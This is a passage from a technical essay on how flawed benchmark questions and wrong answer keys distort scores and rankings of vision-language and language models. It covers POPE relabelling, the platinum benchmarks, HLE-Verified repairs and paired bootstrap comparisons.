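Model A is one percentage point ahead on the questions without defects but 1.4 points behind overall. Most of this shift comes from the 40 questions in the last two rows, where Model A loses points for objecting to the question. How often this happens in practice depends on whether real models object at all.

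### Do models object to flawed questions?

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this, *MM-UPD*. The team damaged questions from MMBench by removing the right option (820 questions), replacing all the options with those of another question (919) or swapping the picture (356). A model got credit only if it answered the original question correctly and declined to answer the damaged version. Giving the missing right answer also counted as declining.

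| Model | Original questions | Pairs, right option removed | Pairs, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 62.4% |

(The accuracies on original questions are for the set with the right option removed, with a prompt chosen to raise accuracy. The originals for the swapped pictures gave slightly lower figures.)

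LLaVA-1.5 almost never objected, although it did well on the original questions. Adding the option "None of the above" raised its score on pairs with the right option removed to 38.8%, but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. Telling models they could reject all the options made them more willing to object, but most then rejected more sound questions too. An extra option therefore reduces the penalty for objecting, but doesn't make the test equally fair to every model.

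Later researchers criticised tests of this kind as too easy. *TUBench* (2024) points out that rules such as swapping pictures often produce questions that have little to do with the picture, so models easily recognise them as unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that the damage had left clues in the text of MM-UPD, and a simple classifier using only that text could tell solvable from unsolvable questions about 90% of the time.

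He and Chen's benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs. Its unanswerable questions ask about details that are too small, hidden or outside the frame. He and Chen gave 11 models a test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. When they asked the questions directly, open models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and closed models declined 16.3%. When they asked whether the picture was sufficient to answer, the same groups recognised 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable questions. On unanswerable counting questions, none of the untrained models declined more than 13% of the time when asked directly.

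The models can therefore often detect the problem but answer anyway, though the size of the difference is less certain. When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 98.7% of the unanswerable ones but also more than 60% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B scored 96.7%, but He and Chen had used the same model to decide which unanswerable questions to keep, so this figure is partly circular. All three closed models were also smaller, cheaper versions.

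Li and colleagues tested 14 models on the deliberately flawed questions in *MMPCBench* without hinting that anything was wrong. Three judge models decided whether each reply explicitly pointed out a fault, and their majority verdict matched people's on 88% of a sample of 180. On average, the models pointed out a fault in 33.2% of the questions. The rate was highest for Qwen3-VL-235B (60.0%) and lowest for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision (14.9%), with GPT-5.2 at 28.2%.

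| Fault in the question | Average share noticed |
|---|---|
| Answer can't be inferred from the input | 71.4% |
| Picture from an unrelated subject | 56.9% |
| Picture missing | 46.0% |
| Text contradicts itself | 39.0% |
| Text contradicts the picture | 30.7% |
| Question text missing | 27.2% |
| Unclear what is being asked | 23.1% |
| Important parts of the picture obscured | 19% |
| Ambiguous wording | 15.7% |
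| Two pictures contradict each other | 12.4% |

Models flagged questions no more often when about 80% of the important visual detail was missing than when 30% was. They flagged ambiguous wording less often than almost any other fault. Both faults can easily enter a benchmark by accident, so models will probably answer most such questions as if they were sound.

Differences between models affect rankings more than the average does. Qwen3-VL-235B objected to 93% of the mismatched pictures and GLM-4.6V to only 18%. On an ordinary benchmark, Qwen3-VL-235B would lose more points on these questions than GLM-4.6V if it objected instead of choosing an option. But it might still choose one, since Li and colleagues counted a reply as an objection even if it also gave an answer.

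A separate test on 639 valid questions suggests that models seldom lose a point for objecting unnecessarily. Qwen3-VL-235B wrongly found a fault in 18.8% of the questions but fully refused to answer only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a fault in 1.6% and refused none. Before this test, the team had to filter out original questions that were already ambiguous or contradictory.

For five models, the reasoning written before the final answer was also available. On average, the reasoning identified a fault in 47% of the questions, while the final answer did so in only 28%. Of the faults identified in the reasoning, 46% were missing from the final answer. Auditors can search saved reasoning for remarks such as "the picture does not match the question", which may reveal flaws that the final answers don't.

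Why models answer anyway is less clear. He and Chen suggest that training rewards helpful answers much more than it rewards declining. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation does the same. Hasanov and colleagues made a small LLaVA model decline more often by changing a few features of its internal activity. This worked best when the question didn't fit the picture or the options. It worked less well when only the right option was missing and the remaining options were still plausible, as they often are in real benchmarks.

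### Why flaws matter most near the top

As models improve, flawed questions account for a growing share of their apparent errors. If a model never matches a wrong key, the share of its apparent errors caused by wrong keys is

*e* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*a*).

Here are the results when 5% of the keys are wrong.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Observed score | Errors caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
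| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

One of the last two models fails sound questions five times as often as the other, but their observed error rates, 9.7% and 5.9%, are much closer. A reader of the leaderboard would therefore underestimate how much more reliable the better model is.

Rankings at the top are also the easiest to disturb, because the scores there are often close. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted leaderboard positions for several kinds of noise, including flawed questions. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

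*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* measures how many of the errors left when scores are near the top come from the models rather than flawed questions. An MIT team rechecked 3,662 questions from 15 benchmarks that most developers considered solved. For most of the text benchmarks, they inspected every question that at least one leading model had missed, corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. They call the remaining 3,000 questions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect model should score 100%.

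The table shows the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning for four of the text benchmarks. SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and the Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Errors before | Errors after | Errors caused by flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
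| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

More than three-quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP were therefore caused by flawed questions, but nearly all the failures on Winograd were real model errors. A score near the top doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from the model or the questions.

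GSM8K is also a real example of scores above the simple ceiling. With 27 flawed questions out of 300, a model that got every flawed question wrong could score at most 91%, but the average score was 96.6%. Cleaning removed only about five errors per model, so the models must have matched the original key on roughly 22 of the 27. Lucky guesses are unlikely because the answers are numbers and the questions aren't multiple choice. Memorisation may explain some matches, but many badly written problems still have an obvious intended answer that a model can find without having seen the key. Counting such problems as flawed sets the ceiling too low.

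The only picture benchmark in the collection was VQA-v2. The team limited it to yes/no questions, relabelled all 600 by hand and removed 352 (59%). One removed question asks whether a baby is wearing socks, which the picture doesn't show. The 59% may overstate the share of ambiguous questions, because VQA-v2 pairs similar pictures that have different answers, and the team dropped both questions in a pair if either was ambiguous. If ambiguity was the only reason for removal, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 59%.

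Cleaning also exposed failures that the flawed questions had hidden. In one school problem, 4,422 students need buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. On the 248 VQA-v2 questions left after cleaning, the best models of early 2025 still made six errors and GPT-4o mini made 29.

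## When corrected labels change the ranking

Correcting a benchmark's answer keys changes the ranking only if some models gain more than others. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models on POPE. With corrected labels, the models' scores changed by anywhere from −0.6 to +5.5 points, and all 17 changed rank.

### Relabelling POPE

Two people went through POPE's 500 pictures and agreed on a label for each object in the questions: visible, not visible or ambiguous. Comparing these labels with the original answers gave the following error rates.

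| Original key | Set | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | the same questions in all three sets | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No" | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No" | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No" | average of the three | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers in the key come from labellers confusing similar things, such as parsley with broccoli or a kite with an umbrella. The wrong "no" answers come from objects the labellers overlooked. These oversights were rare in the random set, which asks about unlabelled objects chosen at random. They were more frequent in the popular set, which asks about common objects, and in the adversarial set, the hardest of the three.

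Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answer keys, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored the models again. Between 2,684 and 2,774 of the 3,000 questions remained in each set. The table shows F1 averaged over the three sets and how often each model answered "yes" to the original questions.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Original F1 | Rank | Corrected F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
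| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% | 4 | 91.1% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8% | 89.4% | 5 | 90.6% | 15 |
| Ovis2-2B | 49.3% | 89.4% | 6 | 91.8% | 9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% | 7 | 89.8% | 16 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 49.7% | 89.3% | 8 | 91.1% | 13 |
| Ovis2-1B | 48.7% | 88.8% | 9 | 92.2% | 6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 49.0% | 88.8% | 10 | 91.1% | 11 |
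| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8% | 11 | 88.2% | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9% | 13 | 92.8% | 5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 43.7% | 86.9% | 15 | 92.1% | 7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 40.7% | 86.6% | 16 | 92.0% | 8 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 40.2% | 85.7% | 17 | 90.7% | 14 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. It is almost exactly 0 for these two rankings, so a model's original rank doesn't help predict its corrected rank. The change in F1, however, is closely related to how often a model answered "yes" (second column). Models that answered "yes" less often gained more, with a correlation of −0.97.

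### Why the cautious models rose

InternVL2.5-26B and InternVL2.5-78B are open models from the same family, with 26 and 78 billion parameters. With corrected labels, the smaller model fell from 1st to 10th and the larger one rose from 12th to 2nd.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 99.0% | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.9% |

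InternVL2.5-78B is the more cautious of the two. It answered "no" for 254 of the 1,500 objects labelled as present in the original keys. The relabellers found at least 185 of those objects (73%) absent or doubtful, so "no" was a reasonable answer that had been scored as an error.

InternVL2.5-26B had few wrong answers that the corrected labels could make right, and it lost points that it should not have had. The random set contained 226 ambiguous questions, nearly all with the key "yes". InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" to 201 of them and InternVL2.5-78B to 135. The published counts also imply that the 26B model matched between 51 and 75 of the 139 wrong "yes" keys, while the 78B model matched between 21 and 33. The probability of matching a wrong key, *g* in the earlier score formula, was therefore 37–54% for the 26B model and 15–24% for the 78B model on these questions.

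The rankings by precision and by recall both stayed roughly the same. The relabelling changed how many points each kind of answer earned, but it did not change which models looked cautious and which looked bold.

### Why uneven errors matter more

The same number of wrong keys can do much less harm if they are spread evenly over "yes" and "no". Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, half keyed "yes" and half keyed "no", and 50 of the keys are wrong. The rates for wrong "yes" keys are similar to those of the two InternVL models, and the other rates are invented.

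| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when the object is clearly there | 90% | 97% |
| Says "no" when it is clearly absent | 98% | 90% |
| **Average of the two** | **94.0%** | **93.5%** |
| Matches a wrong "yes" key | 20% | 45% |
| Matches a wrong "no" key | 50% | 25% |
| **Score if 25 wrong keys are "yes" and 25 are "no"** | **91.1%** | **90.6%** |
| **Score if all 50 wrong keys are "yes"** | **90.5%** | **90.9%** |

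When 5% of the keys in a yes/no benchmark are wrong, the ranking of two models can depend on how the errors are split between "yes" and "no" keys. If the split is even, each model gains points on one kind of wrong key and loses them on the other, and the better model stays ahead. If all the wrong keys are "yes", the model that answers "yes" more readily overtakes it. An auditor who reports only the 5% error rate leaves out the split that determines which model ranks higher.

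### Ambiguous questions, F1 and close scores

The corrected ranking depends partly on the decision to drop ambiguous questions. On the random set, InternVL2.5-26B led InternVL2.5-78B by 94.7% to 90.4% before the correction and trailed by 95.0% to 95.5% after it. The published counts are detailed enough to estimate what each change would have done alone:

- Dropping the ambiguous questions but keeping the wrong keys would have left InternVL2.5-26B ahead, with 94.0–95.5% against 92.0–93.0%.
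- Correcting the wrong keys but keeping the ambiguous questions would also have left it ahead, with 94.2–95.5% against 92.5–93.4%.

The ranking on this set therefore reversed only with both changes. Averaged over the three sets, either change alone would have brought the two models roughly level, and together they put InternVL2.5-78B 2.8 points ahead. Someone who counts a teddy bear as a bear would keep some of the dropped questions and get a different ranking.

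The choice of F1 also makes the change in ranking look larger. F1 ignores correct "no" answers, and after the correction only 43% of the labels are "yes", down from 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the proportion of each. By this measure, InternVL2.5-26B still falls from 3rd to 10th, but InternVL2.5-78B only moves from 4th to 3rd, and the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.47 instead of 0. Much of InternVL2.5-78B's rise from 12th to 2nd under F1 is therefore a correction of F1's bias toward models that say "yes".

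Close scores also exaggerate changes in rank. The top 12 models were originally within 1.4 points of one another, so a small gain could move a model past several others. Scores are still close after the correction, with only 0.2 points between the 10th model and the 13th.

Still, the new ranking is more consistent. Ovis2-4B, Ovis2-8B and InternVL2.5-78B are the top three on all three corrected sets, whereas each of the original sets had a different top three. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the 139 reversed keys give the sets more "no" questions in common. But the original sets already shared half of their questions, and their top threes still differed.

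### Telling a real change from noise

Neuhaus and Hein report no error bars. A different sample of 500 photographs would have given somewhat different scores, and an auditor needs to know whether it could also have changed the ranking.

Models should be compared question by question, in a paired comparison. Suppose two models each score about 90% on 1,000 questions. Model A alone is right on 38 questions and model B alone on 22, so A leads by 1.6 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the uncertainty on that lead is ±2.6 points, so it could be noise. But the models got the same result on the other 940 questions, which therefore favour neither. Counting only the 60 questions on which they differ reduces the uncertainty to ±1.5 points, slightly less than A's lead.

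*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that one error bar per model cannot, in general, settle every comparison on a leaderboard, because the noise depends on which two models are being compared.

Questions about the same picture in POPE aren't independent, so the auditor should resample whole pictures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times those that ignore the repetition.

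A paired bootstrap combines both ideas:

1. Save both models' answers to every question, and mark them with the old and the new keys.
2. Draw 500 pictures at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some pictures will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the questions about the drawn pictures. Calculate both models' F1 with the old keys and again with the new ones.
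4. Record the gap between the models under each set of keys, and how much the gap changed.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the range for each quantity.

If the range for the new gap excludes zero, the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain the lead. The correction favoured one model if the range for the change in the gap excludes zero, which can happen even when the range for the new gap includes zero.

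This toy version uses five pictures and counts correct answers instead of computing F1. Each entry is model A's count minus model B's.

| Picture | Old keys | New keys | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **+2** | **+4** |

The new keys seem to put A ahead. Suppose the first draw is pictures 2, 5, 5, 4 and 1. A trails B by one answer under the old keys and ties B under the new ones, so the change is +1 instead of +4. In 453 of the 3,125 possible draws (14.5%), the change is zero or favours B. Five pictures are too few to show that the correction helped A.

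Bootstrapping the gap between two models requires their individual answers, but the published totals for POPE are enough to bound the uncertainty. The number of questions that only one of the models gets right cannot exceed their combined errors, and the uncertainty in the gap grows with the square root of that number. On the random set, InternVL2.5-26B made 158 errors under the original keys and InternVL2.5-78B made 266. The 26B model's lead of 108 questions is well beyond the margin of about 40 that chance could explain if the questions are independent. With the corrected keys, the models made 120 and 102 errors, respectively. The margin is now between 23 and 29 questions, so the 78B model's lead of 18 could be due to chance.

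On this set, the correction turned a clear lead for one model into a tie. On the adversarial set, InternVL2.5-78B already led by 93 questions with the original keys, and the correction widened its lead to 166. The switch in the average ranking combines these two changes. Grouping by picture would probably widen all the margins.

The bootstrap doesn't account for the relabellers' mistakes, because every draw uses the same labels. An auditor can check how much their judgement matters by repeating the analysis with the ambiguous questions dropped, then with all of them marked "yes", then with all of them marked "no".

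### When the order stays the same

Earlier work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, found that corrections hardly affected rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. For ImageNet, software flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation photographs as possibly mislabeled. Crowd workers found errors in 2,916 of them and agreed on a new label for 1,428. Correcting these labels and removing the unresolved photographs left the ranking of 34 classifiers largely unchanged.

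The "destabilize" in the title refers to how model rankings could change if wrong labels were more common. On the 1,428 relabelled photographs alone, the large classifier NASNet ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The small classifier ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

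The comparison itself partly causes that reversal, because a classifier's top answer can't match both the old label and the new one. A classifier that matches more of the old labels therefore has fewer chances to match the new ones. The software used another classifier, ResNet-50, to flag errors and propose new labels, which may help explain why ResNet-50 rose to second.

To see how common errors must be before they matter, the researchers gradually removed correctly labelled photographs. A model's corrected accuracy is then

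*N* × *A*₁ + (1 − *N*) × *A*₂,

where *N* is the share of photographs that originally had a wrong label, *A*₁ is the model's accuracy on those and *A*₂ its accuracy on the rest. ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when *N* reaches 9%. In the actual test set it was 2.9%, though this counts only errors that the software flagged. Experts later checked a sample that included unflagged photographs, and their results imply an *N* of about 5.6%, still below the crossing point.

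POPE had more flaws than this, and they were also more concentrated. ImageNet's errors are spread over 1,000 categories, so a model can't benefit from most of them through a single habit, such as saying "yes". POPE has only two answers, most of its errors are on one of them, and models differ in how readily they give that answer.

Even POPE's corrected labels don't always change the ranking. Ding and Zhang (2026) used them to regrade *SpecLook*, their method for speeding up models that zoom in on pictures. A small model answers first and chooses a region to enlarge, and a larger model is used when the answer is uncertain. The table shows SpecLook's lead in accuracy, with each of two larger models, over SpecEyes, an earlier method that uses the same small model.

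| POPE set | DeepEyes-7B, original | DeepEyes-7B, corrected | Thyme-RL, original | Thyme-RL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Popular | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

SpecLook stayed first in all six comparisons, and its lead grew in five. The leads were as small as those between many models in Neuhaus and Hein's ranking, so large gaps can't explain why the order held. A more likely reason is that the two methods share a small model, which answers many of the flawed questions the same way in both.

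The correction affected individual answers just as strongly as before. On POPE, the small model gave 234 confident answers without zooming that were wrong under the original labels. In 225 of them, it answered "no" about an object labelled as present. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 answers are right and another 41 are removed as ambiguous. Together these make up 76% of the 234, close to the share of InternVL2.5-78B's misses that came from flawed questions.

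Ding and Zhang also bootstrapped their main results over pictures, using the original labels. Averaged over the two larger models, SpecLook led SpecEyes by 1.2 to 3.8 points across POPE and two other benchmarks. Ding and Zhang did not publish a range for the corrected labels, and a lead of half a point on one set may well be noise.

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* reports that 27 models kept roughly the same order after the DatologyAI team cleaned 33 datasets. The team doesn't regard this as strong evidence of quality. The models differ so much in ability that almost any set of questions can separate the weakest from the strongest. Even random subsets reproduced the overall ranking, so the team calls rank correlation a "low-bar" measure.

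Spearman's correlation between the original and corrected rankings can stay high even when the top model changes. If the first and fifth of 27 models swap places and the rest stay where they are, the correlation is still 0.99. A reader who used the original ranking to find the best model would choose the one that comes fifth after correction.

The team's own results include a large swap in ranking between two models. On the original general questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 78.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.3%, but on the cleaned ones they scored 59.4% and 62.1%. The swap must have come from the steps that changed the answer format and removed questions that models could answer without the picture. Removing flawed questions can't have caused it, because the judge model was given only questions that every model had failed, so discarding them left each model's number of correct answers unchanged.

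### Prompt format can reorder models too

A ranking can change even when the questions and answer key stay the same. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five image benchmarks with 48 versions of the prompt. The versions differed only in the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around the labels, and the separator between options (a line break, comma or semicolon). The researchers rotated the options to rule out order effects.

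On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of general knowledge, LLaVA-OV ranked second to last when the options were on separate lines and had lowercase letters in brackets, like "(a)". It ranked first when the options had uppercase letters, full stops and commas, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats. These formats are a worst case, and rankings were much steadier on some other benchmarks, especially HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution pictures.

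The cause appears to be how software splits text into pieces, called tokens, before a model reads it, and to have little to do with vision. Some versions of this software join the opening bracket to the letter, so the model receives "(A" as one token. Accuracy was on average 30.6 points lower for LLaVA-OV and 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 when the bracket and letter were joined. Gemma-3's scores varied least, and its software always keeps the letter separate. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that MMMU and MMMU-Pro use the "(A)" format.

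Newer models' scores vary less with format, but still enough to matter in a close ranking. On V\*Bench, whose questions are about small details, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B in 7 of the 48 formats.

A range of four points is about as large as the biggest gains from POPE's corrected labels. An auditor who corrects the labels and then reruns the models with a slightly different prompt could easily confuse the effect of the prompt with the effect of the labels. Regrading the saved answers, as Ding and Zhang did, is safer because only the labels change.

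## Repairing, removing or keeping flawed questions

Once reviewers have confirmed that a question is flawed, there are six ways to handle it. The best one depends on the state of the answer key and the cause of the flaw.

| Choice | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the key | wrong key | the new key can be wrong too |
| Accept several answers | several right answers | guessing earns more points |
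| Rewrite the question or options | unclear wording, missing context, faulty options | every model has to answer again |
| Replace the picture | unreadable or mismatched picture | every model has to answer again, and the new picture needs checking |
| Remove the question | no right answer, or an ambiguity nobody can repair | fewer questions and a different mix |
| Keep it with a warning | unsettled cases | the score still includes doubtful marks |

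The auditor can regrade saved answers after changing the answer key, accepting a second answer or removing a question, because these changes don't affect the model's input. Rewording a question or replacing its picture means running every model again. Companies withdraw old models, so nobody can rerun them to update some older leaderboard entries.

Accepting several answers works well for free text, where a few extra synonyms barely raise the score from guessing. On a four-option question, accepting two options raises the chance score from 25% to 50%. On a yes/no question, accepting both answers gives every model the point, so the auditor should rewrite or remove the question instead.

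Rewriting a question can change what it tests. Some edits, such as adding "under US law" to a legal question, only state what its author assumed. Others do more. Changing "Is there a bear in the image?" to "Is there a live bear in the image?" makes clear that a teddy bear doesn't count, but it also hints that the picture may contain a toy.

Questions with lost context or mixed-up pictures are easy to repair if the original source still exists, because someone can copy the missing equation or the right picture back in. Substituting a different photograph of a similar scene effectively creates a new question, which two people should check from scratch.

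Removing flawed questions makes scores only slightly less precise. Cutting a benchmark from 2,500 questions to 1,811 widens the margin of error on a score of 40% from about ±1.9 to ±2.3 points. The publisher can keep and label questions that reviewers can't settle, and report scores with and without them to show whether they affect the ranking.

### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. About 14% of the questions require a picture. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. Every model had to fail a free-text question, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. Experts then reviewed the questions but did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

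FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

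Phan and colleagues had experts review a biology, chemistry and health subset and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each group settled disputes. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence that confirmed the answer, such as a decades-old paper, and the others did not.

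The two sides may also have had different standards for a right answer. Some of the multiple-choice questions are meant to have the most plausible option as their answer, even if it isn't perfect. A reviewer who looks for a fully correct option will reject a question that its author considers sound. Adding "most plausible" to the question would make the standard clear. Rewording can't help when the answer key is based on a contributor's own laboratory experience, because outsiders have nothing to check it against. Such a question should carry a warning until someone publishes the evidence.

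### How HLE-Verified repaired the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe a check of all 2,500 questions. The team is from Alibaba and includes members of the group that builds the Qwen models. They worked in five steps:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately.
2. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key.
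3. In-house experts approved a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the key were right.
4. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction. Models proposed others.
5. In-house experts chose or combined the proposals, keeping edits small and preserving what the question was meant to test. They labelled a question uncertain if they could not verify it.

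As of February 27, 2026, 668 questions had passed unchanged, 1,143 had been revised and 689 were uncertain. The paper's first version, dated February 15, listed 641 unchanged questions and 1,170 revised ones.

Most of the questions with wrong answers needed a new key. For example, one question is about which part of the brain is damaged in a patient with paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye. The old key was the reticular formation, and the new one is the midbrain. In a chemistry question, the masses of the molecules were wrong and the problem had no consistent solution, so the experts corrected the numbers in the question.

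At least one repair, to a question about speculative decoding, is debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the drafts should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original key is "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The new key is exactly 1, the theoretical value. Someone who has built such a system could defend the old key, so this looks like a question with several right answers. Adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question would have ruled out the old key.

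Zhai and colleagues name eight models in their description of the tests but list scores for only seven. Each score is an average over five runs. The last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer key changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
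| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The paper summarises the overall gains as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that the correction broke a tie. The models also looked less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions.

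The table also shows roughly how many questions had a new text or key. If the scores on all other questions stayed the same, the overall gain is the gain on the revised questions multiplied by their share of the total. For five of the seven models, this gives a share of 26%. The scores cover only questions without pictures. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* puts the number of these at 2,158, so about 560 had a new text or key. That is about half of the 1,143 revised questions. Most of the others probably had only their explanations corrected, which doesn't affect scores, so the 1,143 is not a count of flawed questions.

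### What happened to the picture questions

Zoom's count leaves 342 questions with pictures. Zhai and colleagues treated the picture as part of the question, so experts had to judge whether the two together were clear and sufficient. The models that attempted the questions in step 2 could also process images.

None of the 19 fault types in their classification is specific to pictures. An unreadable diagram would have to count as missing information or an ambiguous question, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether a question needs a new picture or new wording. The published scores also leave out the picture questions, so the gains of 7 to 10 points are not evidence of how similar repairs would affect scores on a vision-language benchmark.

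### How cleaning can bias a benchmark

Auditors who check only the questions that a model failed will remove flawed questions that lowered its score and keep those that raised it. Suppose a four-option benchmark has 900 sound questions and 100 with no right answer. Two equally good models, A and B, each answer 720 of the sound questions correctly and match the key on 25 of the flawed ones by luck, independently of each other. The auditor checks only the questions that model A failed.

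| Cleaning | Questions left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Remove all 100 flawed questions | 900 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Remove only the 75 flawed questions that A failed | 925 | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| Also discard 60 of A's 180 sound failures by mistake | 865 | 86.1% | 78.4% |

In the third row, model A keeps all its lucky points, but model B was lucky on only about 6 of the 25 remaining flawed questions. The last row adds a judge that wrongly rejects a third of the sound questions it sees, as the panel in Qi and Wang's sample did. Model A now leads model B by almost 8 points, although the two are equally good.

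A model related to A would probably also benefit, because related models tend to fail the same questions. Checking the failures of many unrelated models reduces this advantage. If the auditor removes only questions that every model failed, as DatBench's judge did, the models' ranking stays the same, but all scores rise. Removing 24% of the questions this way raises a score of 50% to 66%. To avoid inflating scores, the auditor should also check questions that models passed and remove the flawed ones by the same standard.

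Corrected keys can also be biased towards models' answers. When models proposed repairs for HLE-Verified, their instructions included earlier models' responses to the question. In-house experts made the final choice, but a plausible answer shared by several models may also have influenced them. There is no sign that the repairs favoured the team's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0.

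The scores do show that the repaired questions are easier for models than the rest. Grok 4.1 scores 43% on them after correction, compared with about 24% on the other questions. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 52% and 40%. There are at least three possible reasons:

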